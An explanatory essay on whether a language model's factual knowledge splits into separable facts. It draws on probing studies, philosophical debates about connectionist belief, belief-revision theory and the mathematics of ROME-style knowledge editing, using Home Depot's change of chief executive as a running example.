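# Whether a language model's knowledge divides into separate facts, and which methods depend on it

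## What it means for knowledge to consist of separate facts

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train on text until it predicts well what comes next. Training gives the model a lot of factual knowledge. For example, it can name the capital of France without looking it up. Researchers who want to inspect, correct or remove this knowledge usually treat it as a list of separate facts, each of which they can work on without affecting the others. This is the atomic-fact assumption. Nobody designed language models to satisfy it, so researchers have to test whether they do.

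The Home Depot (2026), an American home-improvement retailer, announced on November 17 that its board had appointed Richard McPhail chief executive from November 23. *Home Depot announces Richard McPhail as new CEO* (Wenk, 2026) reported that McPhail, until then the finance chief, takes over from Ted Decker. A model whose training text ends before the announcement will still name Decker as chief executive. Suppose its owner wants it to name McPhail instead and wants nothing else about it to change.

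The request does not specify which other answers should change. Some should, such as whether Decker is a current or former chief executive and what job McPhail holds. These are the implied consequences of the new fact. Many more answers should stay the same, including where the company has its headquarters, who ran it in 2025, and who runs its competitors. A change to any of those would be collateral damage. Whether the owner can get the implied consequences without collateral damage depends on how the model stores the fact.

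### Fact triples and the fill-in-the-blank test

Most research on the subject represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The outdated fact is (Home Depot, chief executive, Ted Decker), and the owner wants to change the object.

The usual test of whether a model knows a fact comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a model as knowing (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it correctly fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___". Researchers who study how to change facts in models adopted this convention. For example, *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as storing a triple when it predicts the object from a prompt that expresses the subject and the relation.

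Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence template for each relation, used only facts whose answer was a single token, and had each model rank a vocabulary of about 21,000 candidates. The best model they tried, BERT-large, ranked the right answer first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations. These scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the test, and it still has the same weaknesses.

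The test turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and the correct answer, Florence, the same score to one decimal place, but Rome was listed first, so the model counts as not knowing the fact. Over the whole set, the right answer was among its top ten about 60% of the time. Other templates did better or worse for some relations, which is why Petroni and colleagues called their figures a lower bound on what the models know. The test can also overstate a model's knowledge, since a model can complete a sentence correctly only because two names often occur together. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this early work, reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements to the prompts. A correct completion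 is therefore evidence about one answer to one prompt, and doesn't show what inside the network produced it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for non-specialists, puts the usual number at between 12 and somewhat more than 100. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule in one line:

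$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^{l}$ and $f_i^{l}$ are the outputs of the layer's two parts, attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

Attention carries information from one position to another. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives every earlier token a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. In the prompt "The chief executive of Home Depot is", attention can bring information from the position of "Depot" to the final word, where the model has to produce a name. The MLP layer processes one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a first matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes these through a function that suppresses the weak ones, and multiplies the result by a second matrix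 to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the layer's hidden units, or neurons. All these parts affect one another only through the residual stream (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026).

The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, also called weights. About two-thirds of them are in the MLP layers, according to Barolo. Many recent models divide the MLP layer into smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token.

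Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an idealized way for such a layer to hold a fact. In their example, one neuron becomes active whenever the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, one entry of the output stands for being in San Francisco, and a single large weight connecting the two stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. In practice, they add, the features a model uses rarely line up with single neurons. Instead, the second matrix turns the whole direction that represents the bridge into an output with a strong component along the "in San Francisco" direction, and it can add the opening year and the designer in the same operation. A model can also fit more of these directions into a layer than the layer has dimensions, which is called superposition.

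How the parameters get their values matters as much as the wiring. During training the model reads a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, so a confident correct prediction costs little. Calculus then supplies, for every parameter, the direction of change that would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves all the parameters $\theta$ a small step that way:

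$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. At no point does the procedure reserve a place for Home Depot's chief executive. A sentence that names Decker shifts whatever parameters influenced the prediction, and many of those also serve predictions about other companies or about English grammar. The parameters might still end up neatly divided among facts, but nothing in the procedure demands it. When training stops, the knowledge stops with it. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of September 30, 2024.

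### The comparison with a knowledge base

A knowledge base, such as Wikidata, is a database of triples. Building one from text takes a fixed scheme of relations and a chain of programs that find names, resolve them and extract relations. Language models were attractive in 2019 because they needed none of this. "Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" (Petroni et al., 2019) compared BERT-large with a conventional extraction system that was given the relevant sentences and generous help in matching names. The extraction system scored 33.8% on the Wikidata facts, barely ahead of BERT-large's 32.3%. Whether language models can serve as knowledge bases then became a research program.

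The database analogy concerned the model's output, but a database does more than return answers. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) lists differences that the analogy leaves out, with examples from GPT-3. A database looks a fact up, while the model assigns probabilities to possible answers, such as 83% to London as Alan Turing's birthplace. A database can also record that something does not exist. Wikidata has an explicit entry stating that Turing had no spouse, whereas GPT-3 continued "Alan Turing married" with an invented name. A curator can correct a wrong row in a database, but when GPT-3 put Turing's death in Warrington instead of Wilmslow, nothing in the answer indicated which parameters to change. The model also could not identify the document an answer came from.

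In 2022, AlKhamissi and colleagues turned such gaps into requirements. They proposed five abilities that a model needs to qualify as a knowledge base, which *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) lists as access to its knowledge, editing, consistency across equivalent wordings, reasoning over what it has stored, and explainability. Consistency is especially relevant here, because in a well-designed database every query about a fact draws on a "single source of truth". Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) find in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that language models often lack such a source.

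Extracting triples from a model has become routine. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, prompted a model for triples about one entity, then about each new entity in its answers. They collected 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, and human checkers judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 to be true. This is strong support for treating a model's knowledge as a list, but the list changes each time it is extracted. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran the same kind of extraction ten times on each of three narrow topics, with the same model and its randomness setting at zero. The runs produced similar numbers of entities, but on average two runs shared only 33% to 51% of the entities that appeared in either. Much of the mismatch came from phrasing, since 58% to 69% of entities had a near-equivalent in the other run, and well-known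 entities came back more reliably than obscure ones. So a model has a fairly stable core of knowledge that people can write down as triples, but the triples are produced by the questioning and don't show that the network stores its knowledge in that form.

### Four senses of "separable"

Much of the disagreement about the atomic-fact assumption comes from running together four properties that a fact can have independently of one another.

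A fact is *separable in statement* if someone can state it and judge it true or false without the others. "Richard McPhail is chief executive of Home Depot" qualifies, because the company's announcement is enough to check it. This is a property of sentences and doesn't depend on the network. Some statements, though, are hard to judge without context. "Munich" may be a city or a 2005 film, and the reader needs to know which to judge a triple about it. When Hu and colleagues withheld the description of the subject from an automatic judge, the share of triples it rated true fell from 92.8% to 80%.

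A fact is *separable in storage* if it depends on parameters that other facts do not use. In the idealized Golden Gate example, setting the single weight to zero would erase only the bridge's location.

A fact is *separable under intervention* if someone can change or remove it without changing facts that do not depend on it. Storing each fact in its own parameters would make this easy for anyone who could find the right ones, but facts can be separable even when they share parameters. Suppose a memory has two weights and stores one fact as the sum $w_1 + w_2$ and another as the difference $w_1 - w_2$. With weights 3 and 1, the stored values are 4 and 2. Raising both weights by one changes the first value to 6 and leaves the second at 2, even though both values are computed from both weights.

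Yan and colleagues give the general condition for a common editing method. They treat the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys, the patterns of neuron activity that prompts evoke, to values, the layer's outputs. Changing the value for key $k_*$ leaves the output for another key $k_o$ exactly as it was if

$$k_o^{\top} C^{-1} k_* = 0$$

where the matrix $C$ corrects for how keys vary and correlate in ordinary text. The two keys then do not overlap in the sense that matters for the edit, even if the change touches every weight in the matrix. A database gets the same protection by insisting on unique keys. An MLP layer retrieves loosely, blending stored values according to how closely their keys resemble the new one, and in real models the keys of unrelated subjects can overlap. How far an edit spills over is therefore something researchers have to measure.

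Finally, a fact is *independent of the question* if the same stored item serves every way of asking about it. One database row gives Paris as the capital of France however the user phrases the query. A model can store facts almost separately without meeting this condition. Elhelo and colleagues located small sets of attention heads and neurons that matter for one fact in one question format. Switching off a set damages that answer but has little effect on other facts in the same format, so the storage is close to separate. It also has little effect on the same fact in other formats, so the stored item is not independent of the question. An owner who changed only the parts behind the direct question about Home Depot might find that the model still chooses Decker on a multiple-choice test. In the two-weight memory, a fact can be independent of the question without being stored separately. If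 every wording leads the memory to compute $w_1 + w_2$, one stored item answers all of them, although it shares both its weights with another fact.

### What the methods take for granted

Claim decomposition splits a text into short statements so that a checker can verify each one alone. It requires that facts can be stated separately, but it doesn't depend on how the model works internally. Interpretability research studies what a network's parts do, and it depends on facts being stored separately when researchers look for where a particular fact is stored. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge, and it depends on being able to remove that knowledge while keeping the rest.

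Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer for a chosen fact, and it presupposes separability under intervention. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write the goal as a pair of conditions on the original model $\theta$ and the edited model $\theta'$:

$$\theta'(k) \neq \theta(k), \qquad \theta'(k') = \theta(k') \ \text{ for all } k' \neq k$$

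The edited model must answer differently about the chosen item of knowledge $k$ and exactly as before about every other item. This requirement is the atomic-fact assumption written as a formula, and it appears just after a sentence in which Zhang and colleagues call knowledge in these models "distributed and entangled". Entanglement makes the goal hard to reach. The second condition also makes no exception for the consequences of an edit. That Decker is now a former chief executive is some $k'$ different from $k$, so the model's answer about it must not change. A model that met both conditions literally would name McPhail as the head of Home Depot and still answer that Decker has never left the job.

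## Philosophical arguments about whether beliefs can be separated

Philosophers debated whether a neural network can hold separate beliefs decades before anyone edited a language model, though their subject was the human mind. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then people have no beliefs. They took no position on whether memory does work that way, and they expected some readers to conclude instead that such networks must be bad models of the mind, since people obviously have beliefs.

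### Propositional modularity

The argument starts from the common-sense view of belief. On this view, beliefs are functionally discrete (a person can gain or lose one at a time), semantically interpretable (each has a content, such as that the train is late), and causally active (they produce other beliefs and behavior). Ramsey and colleagues call this combination propositional modularity.

Their example of discreteness is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Henry could not have had this belief without knowing something about cars and refrigerators, but according to common sense, someone with that background can gain or lose the one belief by itself. Their example of causal activity is Inspector Clouseau. A butler tells him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the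 hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes there is a fact about which one he actually used.

In older psychological models of memory, propositions are separable both in storage and under intervention. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labeled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one node and leave the rest alone, or check which nodes a particular search activated.

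### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues then built a different kind of memory, a network called Network A with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It received each sentence as sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate. The training set held ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

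They trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two finished networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added sentence in particular.

They concluded from this that no part of either network is the belief that dogs have fur. Every answer depends on many weights, and each weight affects many answers, so it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition helped to produce an answer about another. There is also no feature common to all the networks that store "Dogs have fur" that a scientist could describe in terms of units and weights. If human memory is like this, nothing in the head matches the common-sense description of a belief. Beliefs would then not exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released.

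The argument applies only to networks that meet three conditions. They spread information widely over their weights, their hidden units have no individual meaning, and their builders offer them as theories of psychology rather than descriptions of the hardware underneath. Researchers can measure whether trained language models meet the first two conditions.

Ramsey and colleagues also considered three ways the network might hold beliefs. First, a belief might be the pattern of activity that a sentence evokes in the four hidden units. But that pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Second, a belief might be the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They answered that these dispositions are inseparable in a distributed network, so one cannot be active while another is inactive,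 as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs. Third, the network might contain discrete codes that nobody has noticed. They could not prove otherwise and conceded that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that it was likely.

### How separable the added sentence is

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B separately instead of adding the new sentence to Network A, so the many differences between the two networks don't show how much Network A would have needed to change to learn it.

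The input codes they printed make it possible to work this out. Number the input units from 1 to 16. "Fish have eggs" switches on units 9 and 10, which are off in all sixteen original sentences. Changing the weights that lead out of those two units therefore cannot affect any of the original answers. Apart from units 9 and 10, the code differs from that of "Fish have fins" only in lacking unit 14. So for each hidden unit $j$, an editor can choose the two new weights to satisfy

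$$w_{9,j} + w_{10,j} = w_{14,j}$$

Changing eight weights gives every hidden unit the same total input for "Fish have eggs" as for "Fish have fins", so the network accepts both. The change leaves sixteen answers exactly as they were. The edited network also rejects "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs", because it already rejects the corresponding sentences about fins.

Removing "Dogs have fur" is harder. As strings of numbers, the codes satisfy

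$$x_{\text{dogs, fur}} = x_{\text{dogs, fleas}} - x_{\text{dogs, legs}} + x_{\text{dogs, fins}}$$

All three sentences on the right are in the training set. Any change to the first layer of weights that leaves the hidden units' inputs unchanged for those three also leaves them unchanged for "Dogs have fur". To reverse that answer, an editor would have to change how the network processes other sentences and risk making its answers to them wrong. The network therefore holds one fact that an editor could add cleanly and another that the same method cannot remove. The difference depends on how much a sentence's code overlaps with the others, which also determines how far edits spread in an MLP layer.

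### Replies to the argument

Critics dispute the inference that beliefs stored together can't be separated. Ramsey and colleagues assumed that activating the units and connections that encode one belief also activates every other belief encoded in them. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offered a specific network as a counterexample. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a very simple network with distributed storage in which one can add or delete a single representation. Such a counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all distributed networks, but it doesn't show whether training tends to produce networks with this property, which an engineer with a trained model needs to know.

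Egan's own, more general reply is that something can be a distinct cause in one science even if it is not one in a lower-level science. Geneticists are right to say that a gene causes sickle cell anemia, even if the complex of molecules that makes up the gene has no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. Similarly, a belief can be a distinct cause in psychology without being a distinct part of a network. Egan also doubts that the common-sense understanding of belief includes any view about how the brain stores beliefs. Children can competently attribute beliefs by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have opinions about cognitive architecture.

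This is a good defense of belief, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to change one. Egan says that adjusting a network's weights can change what it represents, but that it may not be obvious how to do this for a particular proposition. That leaves open how much else would change. Egan also qualifies the story of the forgetful Henry, in a version where Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone. He has then also forgotten that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. These are different beliefs, so strictly speaking he has lost several. Even in common sense, then, people gain and lose beliefs in small groups.

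A related dispute concerns independence of the question, described in the first section. Egan discusses Martin Davies's argument that someone who understands "bachelor" must use the same inner state each time they infer that a bachelor is unmarried, whether the bachelor is Oscar or Elmer. Distributed networks often lack such a state. In an example from Paul Smolensky, the activity that represents coffee in a cup is similar to the activity that represents coffee in a jar, but not identical. Davies concluded that a being built this way would not be a thinker. Egan replies that common sense requires only the ability to draw the inferences, whatever the mechanism. The mechanism does matter to someone editing a model, because a change to the coffee-in-a-cup pattern might not carry over to the jar.

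Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. This test can identify the active belief without finding a separate part for it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls for help would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich (1991) replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* with the case of Clouseau. If Clouseau used his belief about the train, then without it his belief about the hotel might have come to mind instead and led to the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the train belief was not the cause. Experimenters face the same difficulty when they switch off part of a language model to see whether an answer changes. If it doesn't, another part of the model may have produced the same answer.

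In the same paper Stich withdrew the final step of the 1990 argument. Even if common sense is wrong about a great deal, it may not follow that there are no beliefs. That depends on how wrong a theory can be before its words stop referring to anything, and Stich had come to think that this question often has no definite answer. The claim about networks, which is the part of the argument that matters for editing, does not depend on that step.

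### Beliefs as patterns in behavior

Another group of philosophers denies that beliefs need inner parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Daniel Dennett treats beliefs as dispositions that people attribute to one another to make sense of rational behavior. On this view, beliefs are real, but looking for them in the brain is a mistake. In *Two Contrasts* (1991), a commentary on the debate, Dennett accepts that any part of the common-sense theory could in principle be overthrown. Stich points out, however, that on an account like Dennett's, if a creature behaves in the right way, no discovery about mechanisms could show that it has no beliefs.

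Egan's counterexample is a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists control it remotely. Its behavior shows all the right patterns, but the beliefs behind them belong to the Martians. *Against dispositionalism* defends a rival theory, in which beliefs are relations to structured mental representations and psychologists can study how people acquire, store and change beliefs.

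An advantage of the pattern view is that it can be applied to a language model without examining the model's internals. On this view, a model believes that McPhail runs Home Depot if it answers, infers and plans accordingly across a wide range of situations. Separability in storage no longer matters, but separability under intervention and independence of the question still do. The weakness of the view is that any test covers only some situations, so two models can agree on every question a tester asks and differ on the next one. For this reason, researchers who implant claims in models also test how deeply the models believe them.

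### Which other beliefs should change

Even if a model stored every fact separately, so that an editor could change one without altering the rest, the editor would still have to decide which others to change. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the classic reason why this is hard. He argued that we test beliefs against evidence together, as a web. When a prediction fails, something in the web has to change, but the failure doesn't show which belief is wrong. Beliefs near the center, such as those of logic, are harder to give up than beliefs at the edge, though any of them could be revised.

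The AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, makes the problem exact. It represents a person's beliefs as a set $K$ of sentences that contains everything its members imply. Adding a sentence that contradicts nothing in $K$ is simple: the person puts it in and draws the consequences. If the new sentence $n$ contradicts $K$, the person first has to give up enough to stop implying "not $n$", and only then can add $n$:

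$$K * n = (K \div \neg n) + n$$

Here $*$ stands for revision, $\div$ for giving up and $+$ for adding. The difficulty lies in deciding what to give up. Suppose someone believes that Decker is chief executive of Home Depot and that the company has only one chief executive at a time, and then learns that McPhail is chief executive. The three sentences cannot all be true. The person can restore consistency by giving up the belief about Decker, or by giving up the belief that there is only one chief executive and accepting that the company now has two. Each option gives up as little as possible, and logic alone doesn't determine which to choose.

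AGM theory handles such cases with a selection function, which picks the best of the largest sets of the person's beliefs that do not imply "not $n$". The person keeps the beliefs that all the chosen sets share. The theory's axioms restrict the result but allow many selection functions, so two people who start with the same beliefs and learn the same fact can obey every axiom and still end up believing different things. Philosophers have proposed many standards for choosing a selection function but have not agreed on one. Separability under intervention has the same problem, because which facts depend on the edited one is partly a matter of judgment.

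### Twelve problems with editing beliefs

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that knowledge editing is belief revision and has the same unsolved problems, of which they list twelve.

Five of the problems concern what an edited model ought to do. The right response to new information depends on background beliefs, which people editing models had not been checking. A new fact may be compatible with many possible worlds. A thorough test of editing would include changes to core beliefs, but nobody can say what else would be true if, for example, the moon were made of cheese. People editing models usually supply a bare sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in London", without a source or context. Working out the consequences of an edit also takes computation that a model acting in the world might need for something else.

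Three more problems concern measurement. If biologists report that a new species is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. Some test items are too vague to score, such as the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. Most tests also replace a true answer with a false one, although the practical aim is usually to correct mistakes. A test of correction has to target mistakes that the particular model makes.

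The last four concern whether a language model has beliefs to edit. It may simulate the many people who wrote its training text, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. It may be more like a database, whose builders are responsible for its contradictions. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to revise beliefs, so a few extra training steps on one sentence may not cause anything like belief revision. Finally, a model can express 80% confidence through the probability it gives an answer or by writing that it is 80% sure, and an edit may change only one of these.

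Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem of many possible worlds with the sentence "Obama and Trudeau are compatriots". If it is true, both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. They ask what probability a model edited to accept the sentence should give to "American" as Obama's nationality, and find no clear answer. David Lewis proposed picking the possible world most similar to the actual one, but this does not help much here, because making both men American and making both Canadian each require changing one man's nationality.

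A Bayesian reasoner, who holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them by the rules of probability, does get an answer, but the correct result of the edit then depends on the ratio between two tiny probabilities that no one would normally think to measure. Suppose that before the edit the reasoner gives a probability of 0.998 to Obama being American and 0.001 to his being Canadian, gives 0.997 to Trudeau being Canadian and 0.002 to his being American, and treats the two men's nationalities as independent. The chance that both are American is $0.998 \times 0.002 \approx 0.0020$, and the chance that both are Canadian is $0.001 \times 0.997 \approx 0.0010$. Once the reasoner learns that one of these must be true, "American" gets a probability of about two-thirds. If the 0.001 and 0.002 were swapped, it would get about one-third. Storing the new sentence as a separate triple avoids the choice,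 but leaves the model with three facts that contradict one another.

### A test against an exact Bayesian reasoner

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world to get a case with definite right answers. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them, covering 100,000 true facts. Some properties depended on others. For instance, where someone studied affected their likely occupation, and place of birth affected citizenship. The sentences included some errors, as well as statements with "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false". They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on this text from scratch, and it memorized more than 90% of the facts.

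The Bayesian reasoner worked by counting. Its probability that subject $s$ has object $o$ for relation $r$ was

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}$$

where $n_o$ is the number of sentences that gave that answer. For a dependent property such as occupation, it considered each place the person might have studied, took the distribution of occupations among people who studied there, and averaged these by how likely each place was. An edit counted as a large number of new observations, up to 1,000.

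Hase and colleagues then edited the language model with a small finetuning update to the second matrix of its MLP layers and compared it with the reasoner on 5,000 test cases. Agreement with the reasoner's top answer rose from 96% to 100% on the target sentence and stayed at 91% to 92% on other subjects. On a second property of the edited subject, agreement fell from 93% to 76%, and in the cases where the edit should have changed that second answer, it fell from 97% to 1%. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The reasoner's best guess at her occupation then changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's did not. The model also still did not treat the new sentence about her education as true when the words "is true" followed it.

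These edits were close to ideal by the standard of the atomic-fact assumption, because they changed the target and left unrelated facts unchanged. They failed because they also left the implied consequences unchanged. Earlier work had found related failures in pretrained models, but here the probabilities show the size of the error. When the second answer should have changed, the average gap between the model's probability for that answer and the reasoner's grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

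The 1% figure needs careful interpretation, though. The training text stated people's occupations directly, so the model could predict them without learning that education matters, and an edit cannot activate a connection that the model never learned. The reasoner also inferred Coates's occupation entirely from where she studied, and counted sentences calling her a producer only toward the general statistics for her school. That is correct for this world, because Hase and colleagues generated occupations that way, but a sensible reader of ordinary text who had often seen her described as a producer would still believe it after learning that she went to a different university. Even before any edit, the model violated the rules of probability by giving inconsistent probabilities to a sentence and to the same sentence followed by "is true". The average error was 0.40 before editing and 0.52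 afterwards. Hase and colleagues note that their small model lacked basic logical abilities and that a larger one might do better.

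## The mathematics of storing many facts in shared weights

In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, all the facts shared the same matrices, yet updating those matrices changed the target answer and left most answers about other subjects unchanged. Linear algebra explains how this can happen and when it fails.

### A memory made from one matrix

Suppose a memory has to return the right attribute for each of many subjects. Give every subject a key $k_i$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and give its attribute a value $v_i$, another list of $d$ numbers. For each fact, multiply every entry of the value by every entry of the key to get a grid of $d \times d$ numbers, $v_i k_i^{\top}$. The memory is the sum of these grids:

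$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Unless some entries happen to be zero, every fact contributes to every weight in $W$. To look up subject $j$, multiply the matrix by its key:

$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j^{\top} k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i^{\top} k_j)$$

If the keys have length one, the first term is the right value. The second term is crosstalk, in which every other fact adds its own value, scaled by the dot product of its key and the key being looked up. Keys at right angles have a dot product of zero, so a memory with orthogonal keys makes no errors, even though its facts share all their weights. The two-weight memory in the first section worked this way, with keys $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. But a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ orthogonal directions, so if a memory holds more facts than that, some of its keys must overlap.

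Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson proposed linear associative memories of this kind in 1972. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues applied the idea to transformers in ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an editing method that treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as the memory and patterns of neuron activity as the keys.

### The ROME update

An editor wants the matrix to return a new value $v_e$ for the key $k_e$ and otherwise to disturb as little as possible. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the solution step by step. Put the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the old values as the columns of $V$. Assume that $W$ already fits these pairs as well as any matrix can, measured by total squared error. Then

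$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

The new matrix $\hat{W}$ has to make the same error as small as possible while meeting the condition $\hat{W} k_e = v_e$. The standard way to handle such a condition is to introduce an unknown vector $\Lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, which gives

$$\hat{W} K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_e^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $K K^{\top}$, produces the update:

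$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1} k_e)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_e - W k_e}{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_e}$$

Requiring the edited key to return the new value exactly determines $\Lambda$. $C$ is the correction for correlated keys from the first section. The update is "rank-one" because every column of the change is a multiple of one vector.

Multiplying the change by any other key $k_j$ shows how far the edit moves that key's output:

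$$\hat{W} k_j - W k_j = p(k_e, k_j)\,(v_e - W k_e), \qquad p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^{\top} C^{-1} k_e}$$

The vector $v_e - W k_e$ is the intended change for the target, and the number $p$ is the share of that change that reaches the other subject.

Suppose Home Depot has the key $(1, 0)$ and its rival Lowe's has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. Without a covariance correction, $C$ is the identity matrix and $p$ is 0.6, so an edit to Home Depot passes on 60% of the change to Lowe's. If $C$ is computed from these two keys, the update uses $C^{-1} k_e = (1, -0.75)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The dot product of this vector with the key for Lowe's is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, so none of the change reaches Lowe's. An edit can therefore leave the outputs for other keys unchanged even if the keys aren't orthogonal, as long as no key is a linear combination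 of the others and $C$ takes all of them into account.

That stops being possible when facts outnumber dimensions. For $N$ stored keys that span the space, the squares of the shares obey an exact rule:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} p(k_i, k_j)^2 = \frac{1}{h_i} - 1, \qquad h_i = k_i^{\top} C^{-1} k_i$$

The numbers $h_i$ average $d/N$, so for a typical key the total is $N/d - 1$. With 100,000 facts in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 23. The arrangement of the keys determines how this interference is distributed among the other facts. If it is spread evenly, each fact receives about 1/65 of the edit, which hardly matters. If it falls on only a few, it is enough to move 23 other subjects by the full amount.

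Two facts about the same subject need a different kind of protection, because ROME takes the key from the subject's name. A question about Home Depot's headquarters produces nearly the same key as a question about its chief executive, so $p$ is close to one. An edit to the chief executive can still preserve the headquarters if it changes the output in a suitable direction. Suppose later layers read off the headquarters by taking the dot product of the output with some vector $r$. The edit changes that dot product by $p \cdot r^{\top}(v_e - W k_e)$, which is zero if $r$ is orthogonal to $v_e - W k_e$.

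### How interference adds up over many edits

After $n$ edits, the output for an old key $k_j$ has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_{e_i}, k_j)\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change that the $i$-th edit made to its own target. How fast this sum grows depends on whether its terms cancel.

Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative, which is 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose an editor makes 10,000 edits with independent random keys, and the changes have equal length and are unrelated to the keys. Positive and negative overlaps then largely cancel, so the total change to an old output grows with the square root of the number of edits, reaching about $\sqrt{10{,}000}/64 \approx 1.6$ times the size of one edit. If every edit pushed the old output in the same direction, the total would be $10{,}000/64$, or about 156 times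 the size of one edit.

Hu and colleagues conclude that interference grows linearly with the number of edits, without limit. Linear growth requires the terms of the sum to have a nonzero average, for example because most overlaps are positive and the edits push toward similar answers. If the terms are independent and average zero, interference grows with the square root of the number of edits.

Their own measurements show no systematic push in one direction. They computed $p$ for every pair among 128 subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, and found overlaps in every layer of every model. The overlaps were centered and sharply peaked at zero, with heavy tails on both sides, so most pairs of facts barely interfere but a few interfere a great deal. The larger the model, the more tightly the overlaps clustered around zero. After the covariance correction, most pairs of keys in two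 Llama models were close to 90 degrees apart, whereas the uncorrected keys showed no such tendency.

In the first layer of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, $p$ was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same to the other. It was also 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues consider such pairs closely related in meaning, but spelling alone may explain the overlap. ROME reads the key at the last token of a name, the first MLP layer receives little information beyond that token, and both names in each pair end in the same characters. Later layers receive more context, so their keys can differ between the two subjects, although Hu and colleagues found other overlaps there.

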